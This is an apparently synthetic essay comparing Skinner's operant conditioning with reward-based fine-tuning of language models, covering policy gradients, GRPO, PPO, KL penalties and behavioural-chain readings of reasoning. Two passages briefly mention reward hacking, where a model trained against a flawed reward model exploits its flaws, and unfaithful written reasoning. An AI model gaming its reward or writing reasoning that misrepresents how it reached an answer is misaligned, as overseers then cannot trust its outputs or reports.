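# Skinner's three-term contingency and the reward-based fine-tuning of language models

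## Skinner's three terms and how reward-based fine-tuning works

The three-term contingency is the unit in which the American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–1990) analysed learned behavior: a stimulus that sets the occasion for a response, the response itself, and a consequence that changes how often the response recurs. Reward-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. The developers' software gives the model a prompt, samples a reply, scores it with a number, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning, and "reinforcement" is a term from psychology. Writers disagree about whether the two processes have more in common than that word and the order of events, and much of the disagreement is about what each term means in its own field.

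A hungry pigeon is in a box with a disk on the wall and a lamp above it. Pecking the disk brings grain when the lamp is on and nothing when it is off. At first the bird pecks in both conditions, but after enough sessions it pecks steadily in the light and hardly at all in the dark. In reward-based fine-tuning, a language model might be given the prompt "17 + 25 =". The training software draws four answers from the model, say 42, 32, 43 and 41. A checker compares each with the correct sum and returns 1 for 42 and 0 for the others. The software then changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that 42 becomes a little more probable after this prompt and the three wrong answers a little less. Both experiments can be described in the same three terms: the situation (the lamp or the prompt), the response (the peck or the answer) and the consequence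 (the grain or the score).

### Operants and respondents

The comparison depends on a distinction between two types of conditioning, which Skinner (1937) drew in a short reply to Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller, two Polish physiologists who had objected to his account of conditioning. He defined conditioning as any change in the strength of a reflex that occurs because an experimenter presents a reinforcing stimulus, such as food, in a certain time relation to behavior. In Type S, which is Pavlov's procedure, the experimenter makes the food contingent on a stimulus, so food follows a tone whatever the dog is doing, and the dog eventually salivates at the tone. In Type R, the experimenter makes the food contingent on a response, so food follows the press of a lever, and the rat presses more often.

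Skinner admitted that the definition had a problem. If a stimulus already produces a response, food that regularly follows the response also regularly follows the stimulus, and nobody can tell which of the two the food is contingent on. To avoid this, he held that some responses occur without such a stimulus, a statement that he said "must not be made lightly" but that he could not see how to avoid. A *respondent* is behavior that a specific prior stimulus produces, or *elicits*, as a puff of air elicits a blink. An *operant* is behavior that the organism *emits* without an eliciting stimulus, though Skinner later came to doubt the word "emits".

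Skinner claimed only that no stimulus is forcing the response when an operant occurs. He did not think that an animal ever behaves without any stimulation, and he allowed that some stimulus might be able to force the same movement. He expected stimuli of another kind, discriminative ones, to become attached to practically every operant once conditioning had begun. He also argued, against Konorski and Miller, that there is no reason why food should turn a response into an operant while a stimulus still forces it. Behavior analysts also define the operant as a class of responses whose frequency depends on the consequences that such responses have had. The choice of definition makes little difference for a rat at a lever.

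Skinner measured an operant's strength by its rate, or how often the response occurs, because an operant has no eliciting stimulus. Physiologists gauged a reflex by its latency (the delay between stimulus and response) or by the size of the response relative to the size of the stimulus, and both measures require an eliciting stimulus. The experimenter cannot produce an operant at will and, in Skinner's phrase, "must wait for it to come out".

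Skinner (1938), in *The Behavior of Organisms*, reported experiments in which a rat sat alone in a box with a lever and a food dispenser. A pen drew a cumulative record, rising one step at each response, so the slope of the line gave the response rate. W. H. Morse, who wrote a foreword to the book in 2016, recalled that this was unusual because most researchers of the time ran rats in discrete trials and handled the animal throughout the experiment. In a *discrete trial*, the experimenter presents each opportunity to respond, for example by placing the rat at the start of a maze. In a *free operant* procedure, the subject can respond at any moment. The number of responses per minute is informative about the animal only if the animal sets the pace. In discrete trials the experimenter sets it, so researchers can instead measure the share of trials on which the response occurs, or how long it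 takes.

Fine-tuning has the form of a discrete trial. The software presents a prompt, the model produces a completion, the software scores it, and the model does nothing until the next prompt. Discrete trials are still ordinary practice with human learners. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes the usual trial as a discriminative stimulus followed by a response and then a consequence, and adds that this procedure also pairs the stimulus with the consequence. The difficulty Skinner described in 1937, that one contingency brings the other with it, therefore remains in applied work.

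### The stimulus that sets the occasion

Skinner's 1937 reply already puts all three terms in a single formula, as one of three basic kinds of discrimination. In his example, food follows a lever press only when a light is on. A year later, in the fifth chapter of *The Behavior of Organisms*, he wrote that "three terms must therefore be considered": a prior discriminative stimulus, the response, and the reinforcing stimulus. He illustrates them with a pencil on a desk. A certain movement of the arm ends in the feel of the pencil, but only if the pencil is there. In the light, the sight of the pencil marks the occasions when reaching will succeed, and the person comes to reach on those occasions. In a dark room, the person can only grope. The pencil does not force the arm to move in either case, whereas a shock forces a leg to bend.

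Skinner's 1938 book lists the three terms, but *Sources for Skinner's pragmatic selectionism in 1945* (Moxley, 2001) credits a 1945 paper with introducing a probabilistic version of the three-term contingency for verbal behavior. Moxley also sees in that paper Skinner's sharpest turn away from mechanistic explanation.

Skinner wrote the discriminative stimulus as S with a raised D. He wrote the contrasting condition, in which the response is not reinforced, as S with a raised Greek delta, pronounced *S-delta*. Food given for pressing in the light also strengthens pressing in the dark, because the effect of reinforcement spreads to similar situations, which Skinner called induction. Presses in the dark bring no food, so they decline, which is *extinction*. Extinction also spreads back to pressing in the light, but each spread effect is weaker than the direct one, so the difference between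 the two rates grows as light and dark alternate. *Differential reinforcement* means reinforcing a response under one condition, or in one form, but not another. To Skinner, the whole method came down to throwing two switches at once, one for the light and one for the food magazine.

He also tested how much a light comes to affect pressing merely from having been on during reinforcement. Four rats received food for fifty presses each with the light on, and the next day he let the pressing extinguish in the dark. After forty-five minutes he turned the light on. The rats pressed 20.5 seconds later on average, compared with about 36 seconds expected by chance from their rate of pressing at that point. In a second group of four, with the light introduced earlier, the figures were 15 and 60 seconds. The groups were tiny, and Skinner himself asked for a repetition with larger samples, but the experiment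 shows that he was looking for a change in how soon and how often a response comes, not a fixed reaction to the light.

Skinner's full discrimination procedure had a limit that also matters for language models. Every five minutes he presented a light or a click together with a connected food magazine, and he recorded the rat's presses throughout. The record showed how pressing declined in the absence of the stimulus, but it couldn't provide a rate of pressing in its presence, because Skinner determined how often the stimulus appeared. An experimenter can avoid this problem by leaving each stimulus on for a while and letting the subject respond freely. *Eye movements along the establishment of functional stimuli classes* describes a study of this kind by Tomanari and colleagues, in which five people pressed a space bar while two Greek letters alternated on a screen for ten seconds each. Pressing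 was rewarded at varying intervals averaging five seconds under one letter and never rewarded under the other.

Skinner added in a preface of 1966 that the simplest contingencies imply at least one more variable besides the three, the deprivation that makes the reinforcer worth anything. Food does little for a rat that has just eaten. Jack Michael (1982), in *Distinguishing between discriminative and motivational functions of stimuli*, built this into a definition with three clauses. A discriminative stimulus is a stimulus condition which

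1. given that a particular type of reinforcement is effective at the moment,
2. increases the frequency of a particular type of response,
3. because that type of reinforcement has followed that type of response more often in the presence of the stimulus than in its absence.

Under the definition's first clause, a stimulus can stop affecting a sated animal and still be discriminative. Michael valued the second clause because it ties the stimulus to a particular kind of behavior, whereas in cognitive accounts the stimulus merely "signals" that reinforcement is available. The third clause concerns history, and it separates discriminative stimuli from those that elicit respondents. Two stimuli may each make a response more frequent, but we can tell whether both are discriminative only by finding out how they came to have that effect.

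Michael drew a further requirement from the third clause: the reinforcement must be just as effective when the stimulus is absent, or the absence does not count as a difference in reinforcement. Suppose a rat can press a lever to end an electric shock. The start of the shock promptly evokes a press, and the press is an operant, but Michael denied that the shock is a discriminative stimulus for it. When the shock is off, the rat has nothing to escape from, so a press that brings no relief then is not unreinforced in the relevant sense. A tone that marks the periods when the lever can end the shock would be a discriminative stimulus, because relief is equally effective as reinforcement whether or not the tone sounds.

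### From base model to rewarded completion

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The starting text is the prompt, and everything the model adds is the completion.

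*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the common order of training. First, pre-training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives higher probability to each token that comes next in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text in whatever manner the text suggests. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same kind of adjustment to a smaller set of curated examples, such as questions with good answers. Both stages move the weights towards tokens that somebody else has already written, and neither uses text that the model itself produces.

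The third stage begins with sampling, in which the software gives the model a prompt and has it complete the text, usually several times. The software divides all the token scores by a chosen number, the *temperature*, before applying the softmax. If two tokens differ by 2 in score, the higher-scoring one is about seven times as probable at temperature 1, about fifty-five times at temperature 0.5 and under three times at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and repeated samples become identical.

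The completion then receives a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a *reward model*, a separate network trained on human judgements of completions that returns a single number for a whole completion. For tasks with a known right answer, software can check the completion directly. Researchers call this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and *EP-GRPO* (2026) distinguishes it from RLHF by its use of explicit verification in place of a learned model. The checker typically returns 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, according to *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026), which describes such rewards as harder to game in mathematics and programming. With either method, the score normally arrives once, at the end, so even a completion of a thousand tokens gets only one number.

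The last step is the weight update, and here the procedure needs some mathematics.

### The objective and its gradient

Training aims to make the average reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

Here x is a prompt drawn from the training set, y is a completion drawn from the model, and r(x, y) is the reward for that completion of that prompt. The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights, E is the average over the random draws of x and y, and J is the quantity that training aims to maximize. The probability that the model gives completion y after prompt x is π(y | x). Researchers call π the *policy*, and it depends on θ. Because the model produces one token at a time, π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in y, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

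To improve J one needs its gradient, written ∇J: the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight, which gives the direction of steepest increase. The reward is no help here, because a checker that returns 1 or 0 has no slope to follow. The probabilities do have one. For a fixed prompt, the average reward is the sum of π(y | x) r(x, y) over all possible completions, and only π varies with the weights. By ordinary calculus ∇π = π ∇ log π, and putting this into the sum turns it back into an average over the model's own samples, weighted by reward. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, list this step, the log-derivative trick, among the basic tools of the field. With one refinement, the result is

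∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled completion more probable. The factor in front determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The *baseline*, b, can be any number that does not depend on the particular completion. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all completions always add up to one and so ∇ log π averages to zero. A well-chosen baseline makes the estimate from a handful of samples much less noisy. It also changes the effect of a single sample. A wrong answer that scores 0 has no direct effect on the weights when b = 0, but when b = 0.25 the update lowers its probability.

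The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*. In the method that dominates the recent papers, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the baseline comes from the other completions of the same prompt. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard form:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

The software samples a group of G completions for one prompt. The advantage of completion i is (rᵢ − μ)/(σ + ε), where rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the four answers to 17 + 25, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all completions in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, there is no learning signal. The plain gradient does not include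 the division by σ, which gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

The software applies the advantage token by token. *ReCo* (2026) writes each token's contribution as the advantage times the gradient of that token's log-probability, with a correction factor that the next paragraph explains. Every token in a completion shares the same advantage because only the whole completion has a reward, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) notes. If a completion contains nine correct steps of arithmetic and then a mistake, the correct steps receive the same downward push as the mistake. Over many samples, the correct steps also appear in correct completions, where they are pushed up, so the pushes partly cancel.

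Sampling is slow, so the software commonly takes several update steps on one batch of completions. After the first step, the model's weights differ slightly from those that produced the batch. The correction factor is the ratio of a token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the old ones. *Clipping* limits this ratio's effect on the objective. Once a token with positive advantage has become more probable by a set margin, or one with negative advantage less probable by a set margin, moving its probability further in that direction no longer improves the objective.

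A second restraint works over the whole of training. The software keeps a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one with which this stage began, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from it:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the frozen reference model, β sets the weight of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the current model's own completions of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the current model favors completions that are improbable under the reference model. Zhu and colleagues call such a penalty essential where the reward model is imperfect, because a language model trained hard against a flawed score ends up exploiting the flaws. They also describe a common variant in which the software subtracts the penalty from the reward before it computes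 any advantage, so the update depends on both the grader's score and the penalty.

### Algorithms in use in 2026

The older of the two main algorithms is proximal policy optimization (PPO), published by John Schulman and colleagues in 2017. It introduced the clipped ratio, and it gets its baseline from a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO, from a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues, keeps the clipping but drops the second network. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes this change and a later refinement, the DAPO recipe. *Demystifying OPD* (2026), a paper on on-policy distillation, calls GRPO common for mathematics and code. In on-policy distillation, the model still learns from completions it sampled itself, but a stronger model supplies the training signal token by token. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, from October 2026, compares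 its method with GRPO and with a version that adds a bonus for keeping the token probabilities spread out. These are all research papers, and the private recipes of the large AI companies may differ.

*AGPO* (2026) places PPO and GRPO in the policy-gradient family, which it traces to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. It describes these methods as using *on-policy* samples, meaning completions from the current model. This is a little too strict, since old samples enter through the ratio and *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* proposes an openly off-policy method, but it does show the main contrast with supervised fine-tuning. A policy-gradient update can only act on completions that some version of the model has produced, just as Skinner could only reinforce what the rat had done.

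The table sets each of the psychologist's terms beside the part of fine-tuning that most resembles it.

| Term in Skinner's analysis | Nearest part of fine-tuning | Question the pairing raises |
|---|---|---|
| Operant response | A sampled completion | Does the model emit the completion, or does the prompt elicit it? |
| Free responding, measured by rate | One completion per presented prompt, measured by probability | Can a probability per prompt stand in for a rate that the subject sets? |
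| Discriminative stimulus | The prompt | Does the prompt control the completion because of past differences in reward, or for some other reason? |
| S-delta | A prompt after which the same completion earns no reward | Does training supply the contrast between prompts that a discrimination needs? |
| Reinforcing consequence | The reward and the weight update that follows | Is the reward a consequence for the model, or only a number in the training software? |
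| Deprivation | No obvious counterpart | Does a reward need anything to make it effective? |
| Extinction | The fall in probability of a completion that scores below the baseline | Is a score of zero an absence of reinforcement, or closer to a punishment? |
| Operant level, the frequency before any reinforcement | The probability of the completion before reward training | How probable must a completion be already for reward to act on it? |
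| Shaping by successive approximations | Many rounds of sampling and updating | Does reward build new responses, or select among those the model already had? |

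## The case that reward-based fine-tuning is operant conditioning

The weakest form of the claim is that operant conditioning and reward-based fine-tuning share a history, which doesn't make them the same process. Harvard Gazette's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models*, an explainer on work at the university's Kempner Institute, treats Skinner's experiments as a precursor to reinforcement learning. It uses the example of a rat, a lever and a light, and refers to "an important thread" between Skinner's work and modern AI.

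The mathematics gives a closer link. *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a family of psychological models, which it traces to Bush and Mosteller's work of the 1950s. In these models a subject meets a stimulus, responds according to certain probabilities, and receives a payoff that changes those probabilities. One simple version, used by Harley in 1981 and Roth and Erev in 1995, keeps a running total of the payoffs for each behavior. Suppose the chance of each behavior is its share of the combined total, and the four answers to 17 + 25 each start with a total of 1. A single payoff of 1 for the answer 42 raises its chance from 25% to 40%, whether or not the subject is an animal.

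In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) says that, of the machine-learning methods he discusses, reinforcement learning is the most closely related to operant conditioning. This is a weaker claim than saying the two are identical. He also cites the philosophers Mandelbaum and Millière, who think reinforcement learning formalizes the central problem of associationist psychology: how an agent learns from consequences which actions to choose.

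### The argument in three premises

None of these writers sets out the identity claim step by step. Its strongest form needs three premises about the training procedure:

1. The model produces a response before any consequence occurs.
2. The consequence depends on what the response was.
3. The consequence changes how probable that response is when the same context comes up again.

If an operant is a class of responses whose frequency depends on their consequences, then any process that satisfies all three premises is operant conditioning, whatever the learner is made of.

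The response comes before the reward because the model must sample an answer before there is anything to grade. Belomestny and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as feedback on the model's own answer.

The grader determines whether the consequence depends on the response. A checker that compares each answer with 42 makes the reward depend on the answer. A faulty checker that returned 1 for everything would not, but under GRPO it would also leave the weights unchanged, since no completion would score above the group's average. GRPO updates the weights based only on differences in reward between completions of the same prompt, so differential reinforcement is built into the method.

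The change in probability follows from the update rule. Suppose that the four answers are the only ones available, that each has a single adjustable score, and that all four start at 25%. The model draws 42, which has an advantage of 1. A policy-gradient step of size 1 adds 0.75 to the score for 42 and subtracts 0.25 from each of the others, and the softmax then gives 42 a probability of about 48%. In a real network all completions share the same weights, so the result is less tidy, but a small step of size α on one completion changes its log-probability by approximately

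Δ log π(y | x) ≈ α A ‖∇ log π(y | x)‖²

Here A is the advantage and the last factor is the squared length of the gradient. A squared length cannot be negative, so a positive advantage makes the completion more probable after prompt x and a negative advantage makes it less probable. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an empirical finding, states that animals repeat actions with satisfying results and drop those with unpleasant ones. The corresponding statement about fine-tuning follows from the algebra for a single completion and a small step.

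Across a whole batch, reward only tends to make a completion more likely, because the updates for other completions can make it less likely, and so can the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Still, the procedure satisfies the premises about as well as any laboratory procedure could. It is more doubtful whether Skinner's vocabulary applies, since the model may not emit its completion in his sense, and a number in the training software may not be a consequence for the model at all.

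### Behaviorist readings of language models

The broadest reading draws on radical behaviorism, Skinner's philosophy of psychology, which treats thoughts as covert behavior that follows the same laws as overt behavior. On this reading, a network's output is its overt behavior, the activity of its hidden layers is its covert behavior, and the prompt is a combination of discriminative stimuli. Gradient descent, the general method of training neural networks by small corrections to the weights, implements the law of effect.

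Hidden layers correspond only loosely to covert behavior. Skinner treated a thought as a response that consequences can make more or less frequent. The text so far and the weights determine the activity in a hidden layer. The software normally samples only at the output, so for a given text the hidden layer has no alternative responses for a reward to strengthen or weaken. The reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is a better candidate for covert behavior, because the model samples it.

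A more serious difficulty is the verb "elicit". Advocates of the broad reading sometimes say that discriminative stimuli elicit behavior, and linguists use the word in the same way. *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) describes the behaviorist tradition as concerned with stimuli and "the responses they elicited", and cites Skinner as the example. But Skinner reserved "elicit" for respondents, so anyone who says that prompts elicit completions has classed completions as respondents and undermined the claim that they are operants. Advocates can avoid this by saying that prompts *occasion* or *evoke* completions. This makes the view consistent, but it doesn't establish that prompts work that way.

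Gradient descent can't be the law of effect either, because it is also used in training that involves no response. Suppose the pre-training text contains "17 + 25 = 42". The update raises the probability of 42 whatever the model would have answered. In reward training, the software can reinforce 42 only after the model has produced it. If the model does produce it, with an advantage of 1, the two updates are identical for the same step size. The update alone therefore doesn't show whether it was conditioning or copying. That depends on where the token came from and whether its score depended on the model having produced it. Similarly, under Michael's definition, whether a stimulus is discriminative depends on its history.

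Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues make a more cautious comparison. They don't call RLHF operant conditioning but "idealized language feedback", by analogy with the corrections, nods and requests for clarification that children get from adults. They tested two OpenAI models on sentence openings such as "The dog with the cats", which the model had to continue with "is" or "are". People often get the verb wrong when a plural noun follows a singular subject. On sentences like this one, the base model, davinci, was 97% accurate, while text-davinci-003, which had undergone RLHF, was 28% accurate. Across nine types of sentence, the correlation with human scores was −0.04 for davinci and 0.86 for text-davinci-003.

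This result is suggestive evidence at best for the operant reading. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues call it preliminary and say only that RLHF is "seemingly" the main difference between the two models. Supervised fine-tuning usually precedes the reward stage, so a comparison with a base model can't isolate the effect of reward. An operant explanation would also need the errors to have earned more reward than the correct forms. The researchers suggest that annotators may unconsciously have ranked answers with such mismatches higher, but they have no measurements of this.

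Behavior analysts have also run experiments on trained models. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, started from the finding that people tend to keep following a rule after the contingencies have changed. Chatting with a model doesn't change its weights, so an experiment of this type shows how a trained model behaves within a conversation and can't show whether its training was operant conditioning.

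### Tokens and reasoning steps as a behavioral chain

Behavior analysts explain long sequences of behavior as chains. Suppose a rat pulls a cord, which turns on a light, and pressing a lever while the light is on brings food. The light is a discriminative stimulus for pressing the lever. It is also a *conditioned reinforcer* for pulling the cord, meaning a stimulus that has become reinforcing through its relation to food. Each link in a chain needs a stimulus that serves both functions.

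Text generation looks like a chain because a model predicts each token from the previous ones (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). In the usual translation into reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action (*An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation*, 2025). Each token thus changes the situation in which the model produces the next one, as the light changes the rat's situation. This resembles the light's discriminative function but doesn't supply its reinforcing function.

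The behavior analysts Hank Schlinger and Eb Blakely have developed the idea furthest. In *A Mediational Theory of Problem-Solving* (2026), they define a problem as a situation in which reinforcement is available but the response that would produce it is not forthcoming. For example, someone who has mislaid their glasses says "I had them when I was reading the newspaper in the kitchen", which prompts them to look there. Such intermediate responses *mediate* the solution. Schlinger and Blakely predict that these responses will develop in any verbal system, "whether biological or computational", if it has enough training and the consequences differ depending on the last element of a sequence.

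In a follow-up, *Reasoning Machines and Mediational Theory*, Schlinger, Blakely and Xiang apply this to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In their example, a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. Asked how many blue golf balls there are, the model writes that there are 8 golf balls and that half of these are blue, then answers 4. Schlinger and colleagues argue that when people work this way, each step is followed by stimuli that act as "conditioned reinforcement for the preceding step" and as discriminative stimuli for the next. They hold that reasoning models replicate this process.

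Whether each step in a completion acts as a conditioned reinforcer for the one before it depends on the kind of reward. Schlinger and colleagues distinguish *terminal reward*, which depends only on the final answer, from *process reward*, which also evaluates each step. They compare the two to an algebra teacher who marks only the answers and one who also marks the working. With terminal reward under GRPO, every token in a completion receives the same advantage. The step "there are 8 golf balls" becomes more probable because the final answer, 4, was correct, and a false step in a completion that happened to end correctly would be strengthened equally. Terminal reward therefore involves no conditioned reinforcement, because the final result strengthens every step directly, without any contribution from the step that follows.

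Conditioned reinforcement needs either a score for each step or a learned estimate of how promising the text is so far. Rothschild describes learning of the second kind, called temporal-difference learning, in which the system learns to predict future value and uses its own later estimates as targets for its earlier ones. If V is the estimated chance of success and r is any reward that arrives at a step, the credit for the step, leaving aside any discount for delay, is

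δ = r + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose V is 0.5 when the model has read the juggling puzzle and 0.8 once it has written that there are 8 golf balls. That step gets a credit of 0.3 before any reward arrives, because it led to a more promising position. This is close to what the light does for a rat that has pulled the cord. If the model then answers correctly, the reward is 1 and the answer gets the remaining 0.2. Had the model written that all 16 were golf balls, V might have dropped to 0.1, and that step would have got a credit of −0.4. With terminal reward and a baseline of 0.5, every step would instead get +0.5 if the answer was correct and −0.5 if it was wrong.

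PPO has a second network that makes such estimates, but that alone doesn't make the chain account fit, because the software usually blends the step-by-step credit with the final outcome. At one extreme of the blend, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the estimate made just before that token, so the value of the position that token led to isn't used. The chain account therefore fits process reward and some settings of PPO, but not training on final answers with GRPO. Even where it fits, the reinforcer is the evaluator's score for the new position, which the model need not receive as part of its text, whereas the rat sees the light.

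Schlinger and colleagues also point to computer simulations by Bill Hutchison, a behavior analyst and programmer, as evidence that conditioned reinforcement of each step is sufficient for this kind of performance. Even if it is sufficient, a given language model may have been trained with a different mechanism. At the end of their post, they give another version of the claim, that terminal reinforcement makes every link in the chain more or less probable according to the chain's history. This version is true of final-answer training. It is also enough for Schlinger and Blakely's prediction, because steps that occur more often in successful completions become more probable on net without any link reinforcing another.

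It is also unclear whether the written steps mediate the answer at all. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied pipelines in which a model fills in a prescribed intermediate structure before it answers, and concluded that these structures work as influential context "rather than stable causal mediators". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a model trained only on correct reasoning traces still sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct solution. It also reports that researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. In the same article, Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at NYU and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful reasoning.

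A behaviorist can explain part of this. Schlinger and colleagues say that terminal reward strengthens faulty logic as long as the answer is correct, so their account predicts invalid steps before correct answers. The dots are harder to explain. A string of dots may help a model reach an answer, but not in the way a sentence about the kitchen helps somebody find their glasses.

### Language learned without reward

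Some writers use reinforcement to explain much more than fine-tuning. The preprint *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner’s Approach to Language?* presents Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior* as a reinforcement learning account of how people acquire language, and notes that Noam Chomsky's criticism of the book came to mark the start of behaviorism's decline. It argues that language models now challenge Chomsky's position by showing that language can be learned from experience and that reinforcement is crucial to that learning.

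The order of training counts against the second part of that argument. A base model learns most of its language skills by predicting text, before it receives any reward. The davinci model had no RLHF training, yet it chose the right verb in 97% of the sentences that often mislead people. Rothschild classes next-token prediction as supervised learning with labels taken from the text itself, and he compares it to Pavlov's classical conditioning. If he is right, fluent language models are evidence for learning from experience and for some form of associationism, but they provide little support for the idea that reinforcement teaches grammar.

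Behavior analysts also have reservations. In *Toward a Behavioral Interpretation of English Grammar*, Palmer (2023) writes that his field is almost alone in assuming that grammar arises from contingencies of reinforcement, and that this position will be hard to defend until the field can account for a representative range of grammatical phenomena. A post on the blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International expresses doubt that systems trained on impossibly large collections of text reveal anything useful about how children learn to talk. Skinner describes the content of *Verbal Behavior* (2014; first published 1957) as "an orderly arrangement of well-known facts", which he interprets with principles from his laboratory. The book is not a report of experiments on language acquisition.

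Restricting the claim to fine-tuning is a fair reply, because operant conditioning was never meant to explain where a response first comes from. Skinner's rats could already move their forelegs before any food followed a press, and the experiment tested how food changed the frequency of pressing. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) recounts a precedent for learning without reward, Blodgett's 1929 experiments, in which rats explored a maze without food and then improved abruptly once food was introduced. The food changed their performance even though it hadn't taught them the maze.

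However, anyone who adopts this restriction can no longer equate gradient descent with the law of effect, because pre-training also uses gradient descent. The restriction also casts doubt on the broad reading's explanation of novelty, which is that training gives a model many elementary associations and an unfamiliar prompt calls up a new combination of them. Most of those associations come from text prediction, so even if models do recombine them, reinforcement contributes little to the result.

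## The case that the prompt elicits the completion

The claim that fine-tuning is operant conditioning is easiest to defend if consequences alone define an operant. Skinner had a second criterion: an operant occurs without a stimulus that elicits it. In fine-tuning, every completion follows a prompt. If the prompt elicits the completion, the completion is a respondent, and by Skinner's 1937 reasoning no reward can condition it as an operant. Three facts about language models favor this reading. The network maps a prompt to its output in a fixed way, the trainer can obtain a completion at any time, and the model produces nothing until somebody prompts it. Several writers have made the first and last points, but none concludes that completions are respondents. That conclusion also requires Skinner's definitions.

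### A fixed mapping from prompt to completion

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) traces the path from prompt to output in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The network represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers, transforms these lists in ninety-six successive blocks, and then scores each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The weights stay the same throughout, and the only random step is the software's draw of a token from those scores. At temperature zero that step is not random either, so each prompt has one completion.

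Roitblat, in *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, comes nearest to arguing from this fixed mapping. He calls language models "stimulus-response machines" that learn which token goes with which context. But his subject is intelligence, and he doesn't class completions as respondents. He notes that behaviorists regard the circumstances of a verbal response as its occasion, not its cause, and he also uses the verb "occasion" for tokens. He grants that random sampling adds some variability. He considers the direct mapping a precise copy of radical behaviorism's core assumptions, but Skinner would have disputed that description, having complained in his 1966 preface that people placed his book in the stimulus-response tradition "quite erroneously".

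A completion isn't a respondent just because it is determined, since Skinner thought operants were determined too. He wrote that spontaneous behavior has originating forces, but that "they are not located in the environment". He expected that an experimenter who controlled every relevant condition would find operants as lawful as simple reflexes. Even if the experimenter could predict a rat's next press perfectly, the press would still be an operant.

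The argument is stronger as a claim about where the cause lies. With the weights fixed and the temperature at zero, only a change in the text can change the completion, and the text comes from the model's environment. By contrast, a rat's hunger or fear can change its behavior while the box stays the same. However, this holds only at temperature zero, and reward training normally samples at a higher temperature.

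Completions also lack most of what Skinner expected of a respondent. Besides the latency and relative size of the response, he listed a threshold and an after-discharge (activity that outlasts the stimulus). A prompt has no intensity, so it has no threshold to cross, and the delay before the first token depends mainly on the hardware and the length of the text. Skinner also held that a conditioned respondent must begin as a response to some other stimulus that already elicits it, and he didn't believe that singing a song or painting a picture could begin this way. It is just as hard to believe that a language model's songwriting does, because the model's weights are random before pre-training and no text would elicit a song. Someone who classes completions as respondents could object that these criteria were made for muscles and glands. But Skinner made the criteria for operants for rats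 at levers, so they may not suit language models either.

### Completions on demand

Skinner contrasted the lever press, which the experimenter has to wait for, with a dog's leg flexion, which the experimenter can produce at will with a shock. Someone training a language model also seems able to produce the response at will, because the software submits a prompt and receives one completion, or sixteen if requested, within seconds. No named author defends this argument, but it follows directly from Skinner's contrast.

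This argument does not distinguish getting some completion from getting a particular one. The trainer can always get an answer to 17 + 25. To get the answer 42, the software must keep sampling until the model produces it, which takes 1/p samples on average, where p is the probability of that answer. That is four samples when p is 0.25 and a thousand when p is 0.001. At the lower probability, a group of eight completions has less than a 1% chance of including the answer. Similarly, an experimenter who puts a rat in a box can be confident that it will do something, but must still wait for it to press the lever. The comparison with the shock holds only where the prompt makes one particular completion nearly certain, for instance by dictating it.

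### The missing rate of response

Skinner studied an operant "as an event appearing spontaneously with a given frequency", and he considered the use of a rate perhaps the outstanding feature of his method. A language model has no such rate because it produces nothing between prompts. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* describes GPT's architecture as "in a sense, a purely reactive system", on the ground that no step in it stores any information. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) states that traditional models "passively respond to user queries".

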